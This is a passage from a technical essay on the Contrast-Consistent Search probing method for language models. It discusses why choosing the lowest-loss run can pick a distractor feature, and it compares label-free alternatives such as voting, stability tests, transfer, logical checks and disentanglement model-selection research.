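Repeating the whole procedure would not reveal the mistake. When the distractor has the lower loss and half of all runs find it, 999 out of 1,000 repetitions select it. The seed variance of the selected run is therefore close to zero, even though the runs it is chosen from split evenly.

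The comparison assumes probe weight vectors of equal length, which ordinary CCS doesn't enforce. If the weights could grow without limit, both losses would approach zero, and the remaining difference might depend more on how far each run's training had progressed than on the feature it had found. After 1,000 passes, the run that found the stronger feature should still usually have the lower loss, because weights of the same size produce larger scores along that feature.

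Laurito and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that there are only two features. They argue that the loss favours the most prominent of the differences that survive normalisation. If they are right, choosing the run with the lowest loss would probably have found the correct choice on DBpedia in the random-word experiments on Chinchilla, where CCS runs split, because the correct choice was more prominent there than "Banana" or "Shed". On IMDB, the added word was more prominent, so the rule would probably have chosen a probe for the word.

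Farquhar and colleagues reported all fifty seeds instead of only the one with the lowest loss because they wanted to know how robust the methods were. They don't report the losses, so these guesses remain untested. The same is true of COPA, where the best of Schouten and Bloem's thirty runs reached 68%. The direction that seemed to track sentiment had the most strongly opposed scores on that dataset, so the run with the lowest loss may well have been a less accurate one.

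### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about what we can infer from a low loss. The first is that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has a probe with the best possible loss, even if the feature is irrelevant to the answers.

A probe can reach zero loss by tracking only whether a question has an even number of letters. It gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the number is even, and does the reverse when it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe answers "Yes", which is right. "Is ice cold?" has nine, so it answers "No", which is wrong.

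Nothing in this proof depends on letters. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to assign "Yes" or "No" to 600 questions, and each has a probe with zero loss. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only come arbitrarily close.)

The second theorem shows that one can turn any probe, even an imperfect one, into a probe for any other feature without changing the loss. To do this, one replaces each of the probe's two probabilities p with 1 − p wherever it gives the opposite of the desired answer, and leaves them unchanged elsewhere.

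Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No", and the new feature requires the answer "No". The replacement gives 0.1 and 0.8. The two probabilities used to add up to 1.1 and now add up to 0.9. Both sums are 0.1 away from one, so the consistency term is still 0.01. The symmetric confidence term squares the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Before the change, these were 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. Afterwards they are the same four numbers in a different order, so this term is also still 0.01. But the averaged answer has moved from 0.85 to 0.15, and the probe now answers "No". (The one exception is an average of exactly 0.5, which the replacement leaves where it is.)

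The second theorem holds only for the symmetric version of the loss. With the original confidence term, the same replacement would lower the loss on this pair from 0.05 to 0.02, so the wrong answer would score better than the right one.

Both theorems concern probes that can assign any probability to any text. The linear probes used in practice can detect whether the number of letters is even only if the model's activations carry that information along some direction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the theorems don't show that training finds such probes. Which probe training finds may depend on the prompt, the model and the optimiser. The theorems therefore show that the form of the loss alone isn't enough to single out truth, but they can't be used to predict how often CCS goes wrong.

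However, requiring the probe to be linear can be a weak restriction on the training questions. With one prompt, 600 questions give 1,200 texts, and a model like GPT-J has 4,096 activations per token. Normalisation makes the scores of the "Yes" texts average zero, and likewise for the "No" texts. If the activations are otherwise linearly independent, a linear probe can give the texts any scores that meet these two conditions. It can therefore fit any assignment of answers except all "Yes" or all "No", with a training loss arbitrarily close to zero. This follows from linear algebra and isn't in the paper. Burns and colleagues usually trained on all of a dataset's prompts together, which gives about 10,800 texts for nine prompts and makes such a fit much harder.

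### High losses with accurate answers

The early-2023 experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J measured the CCS loss on test questions, which the original paper had not reported. The probes were highly accurate, but their test loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the loss from a constant answer of 0.4.

This is possible because the answer depends only on which half of the pair gets the higher probability. Suppose "Yes" is correct and the probe gives 0.99 to the "Yes" text and 0.90 to the "No" text. The consistency term is (0.99 − 0.10)² = 0.79 and the original confidence term is 0.90² = 0.81, for a total of 1.60. The averaged answer is ½(0.99 + 0.10) = 0.545, which is above 0.5, so the answer is correct. If one pair in eight looks like this, the average loss is at least 0.2 even if every answer is right.

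The experimenter attributed the high losses to overfitting. On the test questions, the probes often classified both halves of a pair as true or both as false, with high confidence, but they usually assigned the correct half a higher probability of being true. Removing weight decay made the test loss much worse and reduced accuracy somewhat.

Collin Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that results on separate test questions aren't essential when CCS can train on the questions you want answered. This is a reasonable defence of using CCS to sort questions, but it doesn't justify choosing the restart with the lowest loss. If accurate probes can have a very high loss on new questions, a low training loss may partly reflect how well a run has fitted its training sample. A researcher could instead compare the runs' losses on held-out questions, which also requires no labels.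 This would guard against overfitting but not against a distractor, because the held-out questions contain it too.

In one experiment by Fry and colleagues, choosing by loss would probably have selected a much less accurate probe. They trained CCS on BoolQ with UnifiedQA T5-Large, a smaller version of the model that Burns and colleagues used. The encoder probe's outputs were much more confident than the decoder probe's, which clustered around 0.5. But the encoder probe was right on only 52.3% of the test questions, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. Fry and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't read CCS outputs as probabilities.

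They don't give the two losses, but they compare their plots with one of averaged outputs in the original paper. If theirs also show averaged outputs, the more confident outputs must have the lower loss. An average of 0.5 means that both halves have the same probability, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.2. An average near 0 or 1 requires one half to be near 0 and the other near 1, so the loss is close to zero. The encoder would then have had the lower loss, and choosing it would have lowered accuracy by 45 points. Over all five datasets in the study, CCS averaged 69% on the encoder and 83% on the decoder, so reading the encoder, as Burns and colleagues did with the larger model, would have been the wrong choice here.

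Levinstein and Herrmann's nonlinear probes on LLaMA 30b had low losses, far below 0.2, but their accuracy was still close to chance.

### A different objective on the same activations

The run with the lowest CCS loss may not be the most accurate probe available, because training with a different loss on the same activations may give a better one. Fry and colleagues tested this with their loss L(MD), which balances small sums within the pairs against large differences. When they chose the balance λ for accuracy, L(MD) averaged 75.6% accuracy, against 71.1% for CCS. It beat CCS on three of the four sets of activations, and they call the finding tentative.

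Results vary widely between datasets, which the average does not show. The table gives test accuracies in percent for the settings that gained most and for two where CCS already did well. CRC-TPC uses only the differences, which is nearly the same as setting λ to zero.

| Dataset and activations | CCS, lowest loss of ten | L(MD), λ chosen with labels | CRC-TPC | Chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, DeBERTa | 50.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 0.00 |
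| BoolQ, UnifiedQA encoder | 52.3 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, DeBERTa | 66.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 0.00 |
| IMDB, GPT-Neo | 62.3 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 0.10 |
| BoolQ, UnifiedQA decoder | 97.8 | 96.3 | 87.3 | 0.79 |
| Amazon, UnifiedQA decoder | 94.0 | 94.5 | 76.8 | 0.71 |

The most striking result is on AG News, a dataset of news topics, where CCS on DeBERTa was at chance even after ten restarts, while the top principal component of the differences was right on 82.5% of the questions. An unlucky seed probably doesn't explain this, because twenty CCS runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with one another and only 0.01 with that component. More restarts would probably have found the same useless direction.

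This result also limits what the two-feature illustration can predict, because its sums are zero, unlike those in real activations. The value of λ that best reproduced CCS was at least 0.9 in every setting, which puts most of the weight on keeping the sums small. A direction with small sums can therefore have a lower CCS loss than a more prominent one that separates the answers better. The emphasis on small sums helped on the UnifiedQA decoder, where CCS beat CRC-TPC by 10 points on BoolQ and 17 on Amazon reviews.

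No single value of λ was best everywhere, and the new loss can't be used to choose one. For a fixed direction, L(MD) rises steadily with λ, so minimising it over λ would always give λ = 0. Fry and colleagues instead chose λ using the correct answers to the training questions, trying eleven values with three probes each and then eleven more around the best one. They suggest finding a value that carries over from one dataset to another, estimating λ from statistics of the unlabelled data, or using a small number of labels.

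### Loss and accuracy across seeds

Comparing loss with accuracy across many runs that differ only in the seed would test the ten-restart rule directly. A limited literature search found no published correlation between the two. Burns and colleagues, Schouten and Bloem, and Farquhar and colleagues could each have calculated one from the runs they already had.

Newer work doesn't fill the gap. Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of CCS varied significantly by layer and reported the layer with the highest accuracy. Choosing that layer requires labels, and their result doesn't show whether the layer with the lowest loss would have been as accurate.

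Loss and accuracy should be compared across runs that share the same model, dataset, prompt and layer. Suppose CCS runs have a loss of about 0.01 and 90% accuracy on film reviews, and a loss of about 0.05 and 55% accuracy on RTE. Pooling them would produce a strong correlation between low loss and high accuracy, even if loss did not predict accuracy among the runs on either dataset.

A correlation coefficient is also a poor summary when the runs fall into two groups. A more informative test would be to draw ten runs at random from a larger set, repeat this many times, and count how often the run with the lowest loss belongs to the accurate group. That frequency could then be compared with the accurate group's share of all runs. The first settings to test are those where runs are known to split, such as SNLI at the answer word in Llama-2-7b and DBpedia with random words in Chinchilla.

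## Other ways to choose or combine runs without labels

Besides using the loss, a researcher without labels can compare runs with one another, repeat them on new samples, apply them to other datasets or check their answers for logical errors. Each check depends on an assumption about how failed runs differ from successful ones.

### Agreement and voting

Before combining runs by majority vote on each question, the researcher has to align their signs. Suppose eleven runs are each right on 75% of the questions and make independent errors. If all eleven have the same sign, their majority vote is right on 97% of the questions. If five have the reversed sign, most of the votes cancel and the figure falls to 57%. To align the runs, the researcher can hold the first one fixed, try all 1,024 ways of flipping the other ten, and keep the one with the highest total agreement. This requires no labels,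 but it doesn't show which side of the final vote is "true".

Real runs often don't make independent errors, because some follow truth and others follow a distractor. Suppose each run follows truth with probability 0.6 and otherwise follows one particular distractor. Most of eleven independent runs will then follow truth about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% if the probability is 0.4. With 51 runs, the figures are 93% and 7%. Voting makes the more common outcome more likely to win, whether or not that outcome is truth.

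In the earlier two-feature illustration, runs find the more prominent feature more often. Voting and choosing the lowest-loss run both favour that feature, but voting does so much less strongly. When the distractor is 10% stronger than truth, a vote of eleven runs finds truth 42% of the time, only slightly less often than a single run, while the lowest-loss run of ten almost never finds it.

A vote works much better when the failed runs all follow different features. If four of eleven runs find truth and the other seven follow seven unrelated features, the vote is right whenever at least two of those seven happen to give the correct answer, which they do on 94% of the questions.

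Between these extremes, grouping the runs before choosing can help. Suppose 40% of a large number of runs follow truth and 30% follow each of two distractors. If the distractors are both wrong at once on a quarter of the questions, the runs that follow them outvote the truthful runs there, so a question-by-question vote is right 75% of the time. A researcher who instead groups the runs that give the same answers and keeps the largest group is right on every question. Neither procedure helps when all runs follow a distractor, as they did when the prompt stated Alice's opinion.

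A researcher can also average the probes instead of counting their votes. A reader of the early-2023 experiments suggested averaging the twenty perpendicular probes, reasoning that they should carry roughly uncorrelated information. Someone replied that a linear combination of linear probes is itself a linear probe, so the optimiser would already have found it if it were better. A further comment was that averaging often helps on test questions because uncorrelated errors cancel. None of the commenters reported testing the idea.

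The reply is sound for a probe trained with labels and scored on its training data. It is weaker for CCS, which minimises its own loss rather than the number of errors, because a more accurate combination can have a higher loss. The further comment is right if the errors are uncorrelated, but perpendicular directions don't guarantee that.

Averaging can also reverse the result of a vote. Suppose eleven probes have weights of equal length, and six follow truth while five follow a distractor that is 25% stronger. Truth wins the vote six to five, but in the averaged probe it contributes 6 × 1 = 6 to the score and the distractor contributes 5 × 1.25 = 6.25, so the averaged probe follows the distractor on every question.

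### Stability under resampling

Researchers who cluster data have long faced a similar problem, because they have no correct answers to test a clustering against. *Stability-Based Model Selection* (Lange, Braun and colleagues, 2002) proposed measuring how stable a solution is as a substitute for cross-validation, the usual test on held-out labelled data. The paper showed that in the supervised case this measure gives an upper bound on the cross-validation result.

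Von Luxburg (2010) sets out the general procedure in *Clustering Stability*, an overview of the theory. For each candidate number of clusters, the researcher

1. creates several altered versions of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding a little noise;
2. clusters each version;
3. measures how much each pair of clusterings disagrees;
4. averages these disagreements to get the instability.

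The researcher then chooses the number of clusters with the lowest instability, usually after correcting for the tendency of instability to rise with the number of clusters even in data without clusters. Cluster names are arbitrary, so the comparison uses the matching of names that gives the least disagreement. For two clusters, this means flipping one run's answers when that raises the agreement. Alterations that are too large can destroy the structure in the data, while very small ones make every clustering look stable.

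CCS always sorts questions into two groups, so a researcher would use stability to choose a prompt, layer or method rather than the number of clusters. The researcher would still draw new samples of questions, train again and compare the answers on a common set.

The intuition behind the method comes from examples such as four equal clusters at the corners of a square. An algorithm that must form two groups can divide the square horizontally or vertically, and the split will vary from sample to sample. When it forms four groups, it finds the same clusters every time. Instability seems to indicate that the number of clusters is wrong.

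In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) show that this depends on the symmetry of the square. They study algorithms that minimise an objective and get arbitrarily close to its minimum as the sample grows. If only one clustering attains the minimum, the algorithm is stable in large samples, whether or not that clustering is meaningful. If several do, and a symmetry of the data turns each into a different one, the algorithm is unstable.

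One of their examples is a set of points spread evenly between 0 and 1, which has no clusters. For any number of clusters, k-means has a single best solution, which is to divide the range into equal intervals, so every number of clusters is stable. In another example, half of the points lie evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. With three clusters, k-means can split either the left group or the right one, and the two solutions are equally good, so the result is unstable. But if the right group has slightly more than half of the points, splitting that group is always better, so three clusters are stable even though the data still consist of two groups.

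The same reasoning applies to the two-feature illustration, where the within-pair differences form four clusters at the corners of a rectangle. One side's length is proportional to the strength of truth and the other's to the strength of the distractor. The best division into two groups separates the clusters at opposite ends of the longer side. If the distractor is 10% stronger than truth, the best division follows the distractor in almost every sample of 600 questions. A version of k-means that always found the best division would therefore be perfectly stable but right on only half of the questions.

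In practice, k-means can get stuck in solutions other than the best one, which can make stability more useful. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) analyses how the starting centres determine the solution. It proves that choosing the number of clusters by stability is reasonable if the clusters are well separated and the starting centres are suitable. But this result only concerns the number of clusters. When truth and a distractor each divide the data cleanly, a researcher who knows that there are four clusters still has to decide which two belong together.

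The result also depends on how the data are altered. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with two bell-shaped clusters that k-means separates almost perfectly. Methods based on resampling chose four or six clusters, regardless of how the starting centres were chosen, while adding a little noise to each point led to the correct choice of two.

Von Luxburg concludes that one shouldn't consider completely unstable solutions, but that it is much less clear whether the most stable one is best. Even the advice against unstable solutions needs care with CCS, because if half of all runs find truth, the method is very unstable but half of its solutions are correct.

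### Transfer to other datasets

A direction that represents truth should work on more than one kind of question. Burns and colleagues took the success of CCS across unrelated tasks as a sign that models may represent truth independently of the task. They measured accuracy, which requires labels, but a researcher could measure agreement instead. The researcher would train one probe on film reviews and another on questions about everyday causes, apply both to the second dataset, and measure how often their answers match after aligning the signs. Two unrelated probes would match on about half of the questions.

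This test can exclude features specific to one dataset. For example, a probe that detects company texts in DBpedia has nothing comparable to detect in film reviews, so its answers there should look arbitrary. But features present in both datasets can pass. If the prompts for both include Alice's opinion, a probe that matches answers to her words could transfer perfectly.

The transfer test can also reject good probes. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, which were trained with labels, carried information about whether science statements without negation were true, but a transfer test on negated statements would have rejected them.

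### Logical tests

CCS uses only one logical property of truth, its behaviour under negation. Other properties could be used to test probes after training. Burns and colleagues proposed using conjunctions to find the sign of a probe, but conjunctions can also help choose between runs. A researcher applies the probe to A, B and "A and B", and checks whether it classifies the conjunction as true exactly when it classifies both A and B as true.

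This excludes some features that satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. The letter-counting probe from the earlier theorem accepts a statement when its number of letters is even. It accepts "Cats are mammals" (14 letters) and rejects "Ice is cold" (nine). "Cats are mammals and ice is cold" has 26 letters, so the probe accepts that too, which contradicts its own answers. Joining two statements with "and" adds three letters, so the probe is inconsistent in three cases out of four:

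| Probe's answer to A | Probe's answer to B | Consistent answer to "A and B" | Letter-counting probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |

A probe for "Banana" and "Shed" should also fail if the researcher adds one of the words at random after each conjunction. Its answer to "A and B" would then be unrelated to its answers to "A" and to "B", so the answers would be consistent about half the time.

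The test works even for imperfect probes. A truth probe that is right on 90% of all texts, with independent errors and equal numbers of true and false parts, gives consistent answers for 82% of conjunctions. A hundred conjunctions are enough to easily distinguish 82% from 50%. But a probe that calls every text false is always consistent, so the researcher also has to keep the original requirement that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. The test also assumes that the model represents the truth of conjunctions. If it doesn't, a probe that has found truth in short statements may fail the test for reasons unrelated to its direction.

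Probes that track beliefs are harder to exclude. Someone who believes A and believes B will normally believe "A and B", so a probe that follows one person's beliefs should pass. A probe for what most people believe can fail on contested claims. If 60% of people believe A and 60% independently believe B, only 36% believe both. But if 80% believe each claim, at least 60% believe both, so widely shared misconceptions pass the test.

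### Disentangled representations

The largest study of label-free selection was on image models. Researchers wanted networks to summarise an image in a few numbers, each tracking a different factor, such as an object's colour, size or position. They call such a summary disentangled. They usually trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, and added a penalty meant to keep the numbers separate. Training used no labels for the factors.

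In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 of these models. They combined six methods with six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 seeds, kept the network architecture the same, and scored the models using the true factors. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and adding penalty strength raised this to 59%. They attribute the remaining 41% to the seed. In many cases, a good run with a bad setting beat a bad run with a good setting.

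Locatello and colleagues then looked for a way to choose good models without labels. They compared the scores with quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found some correlations but no clear pattern. They also chose the best method and penalty strength on one labelled dataset and tested that choice against a randomly selected model. The table shows how often the chosen setting, run with a new seed, did at least as well as the random model.

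| Score used in the test | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score as in the selection | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Randomly chosen score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Even when a setting was chosen using labels for the same dataset, a random model beat it about one time in five. A setting chosen on a different dataset did only a little better than chance. Locatello and colleagues add that a researcher who has found a good setting still doesn't know which of its runs are good. CCS has the same problem when someone uses labelled questions to choose a prompt or layer and then trains a single run on unlabelled ones.

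Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) introduced a label-free score, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. UDR compares each model with others trained using the same settings but different seeds. For every pair, it measures how strongly each number in one model's representation is related to each number in the other's. A pair scores highly if each informative number has one clear counterpart, regardless of order or sign. A model's score is the median of its pair scores.

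UDR assumes that disentangled models resemble one another while entangled models differ. Duan and colleagues base the first claim on a theoretical analysis of why variational autoencoders separate factors. They support the second by citing mostly empirical studies in which networks trained on the same task learned different internal representations.

The UDR study covered 5,400 models, from six methods with six settings each, trained with 50 seeds on three datasets. On the two datasets with fully known factors, UDR's ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four scores that use the true factors. The correlation rose to 0.60 when UDR also compared models with different settings. Those four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR came fairly close to the best one could expect. In one set of tests, the correlation was 0.51 with five comparisons per model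 and 0.61 with 45.

This is good evidence that agreement between runs can indicate their quality. But the correlations combine differences between settings with differences between seeds, so part of the success may come from recognising poor settings. Duan and colleagues also warn of a herd effect. A model's score depends on the models it is compared with, so UDR can't detect a single good model among failures. UDR can also favour models that have learned only some of the factors. In 2020, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* still described label-free model selection as an open research challenge.

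Whether the approach would work for CCS depends on how runs fail. Suppose 20% of runs find truth. If every other run follows its own unrelated feature, a successful run agrees with the other runs on 60% of the questions on average, and a failed run on 50%. Choosing the runs that agree most with the others then picks the successful ones. If the other 80% all follow the same distractor, a successful run still agrees with the others on 60% of the questions, but a distractor run agrees on 90%, so the same rule picks the distractor. The experiments with planted words and opinions show that CCS runs can follow the same distractor.

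### A recent success with agreement

Agreement worked well in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026), which trained small networks to find the grammatical structure of sentences without showing them any correct examples. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with 19 words. Each network grouped a sentence's words into a tree and had to reconstruct the sentence from a single compressed vector. Validity is the share of held-out sentences whose tree the grammar allows. It ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 between networks that differed only in their seed.

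Kemal and Lieck trained 24 networks at a time, kept the eight whose trees most often matched those of the others, and combined those eight by voting on parts of their trees. They then trained a new network on the result. Across 96 networks, a network's agreement with the others had a rank correlation of 0.863 with its validity. In seven repetitions of the whole procedure, the final network's validity ranged from 0.839 to 0.994, a far narrower range than single runs had.

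Selection mostly helped the weakest groups of networks. Keeping eight networks instead of all 24 raised the validity of the combined trees from 0.630 to 0.887 in the worst group, but lowered it from 0.969 to 0.867 in one of the strong groups. Kemal and Lieck chose eight after seeing results scored with correct trees. A rule they had calibrated on a different grammar averaged 0.876 on four of the groups, compared with 0.923 for keeping eight. They note that the final network will have any error the selected networks share.

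The large number of possible answers probably helps explain the success. An eight-word sentence has 429 possible trees of the kind these networks build, so two failed networks are unlikely to produce the same one unless they share a bias. Two unrelated yes-or-no probes agree on half of the questions by chance, so agreement between CCS runs is weaker evidence on any one question, although agreement across many questions can still show that two runs follow the same feature.

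### Why no rule can work for every target

All the methods above choose using only unlabelled data, which limits what they can guarantee. Suppose the activations contain two features, f and g, and would be identical whether f is truth and g a distractor or the reverse. Every loss, vote and stability score would also be identical in the two cases, so any fixed rule would make the same choice in both and be wrong in at least one. Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two cases add up to at most one.

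Locatello and colleagues prove a related result for disentangled representations. They show that any set of two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density can be mixed into a new set with the same distribution. For example, if two independent factors follow bell curves of equal width, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new factors that each mix both of the old ones, but the cloud of points looks exactly the same. A method that perfectly separates one set of factors must mix the other, and one can't tell from the images which set is the real one.

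Label-free selection can still succeed on some datasets. If truth were the more prominent feature in 90% of datasets, a rule that chose the more prominent feature would be right 90% of the time. Locatello and colleagues likewise say that real data may have structure that a method can use if its assumptions match the data. But estimating that percentage requires labels on comparable datasets. People can label the questions they can answer, but truth may be less prominent in the ones they can't.

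A defender of label-free methods can reply that truth and a distractor are seldom interchangeable. Burns and colleagues based CCS on the idea that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model share. If only f behaves correctly under negation and conjunction, the two cases produce different data, and a logical test can distinguish them. This is a good answer when the distractor is a letter count or a random word.

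Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency properties to the objective won't be enough for powerful models, because such models can simulate what other people believe. Those beliefs would satisfy the same properties, so a simulated person's beliefs could still be a candidate. They describe this as speculation, and their experiments with Alice don't settle it. Still, representing what different people believe would obviously help a model predict the text they write.

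Farquhar and colleagues also doubt Burns's hope that there are only a few truth-like features to choose from, because a model trained on internet text would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Experiments are needed to find out how many of these a model represents along directions that a linear probe can find, and the answer may differ between models. A few trusted labels would help, because knowing the correct answer to one question on which two candidate features disagree can be enough to choose between them.
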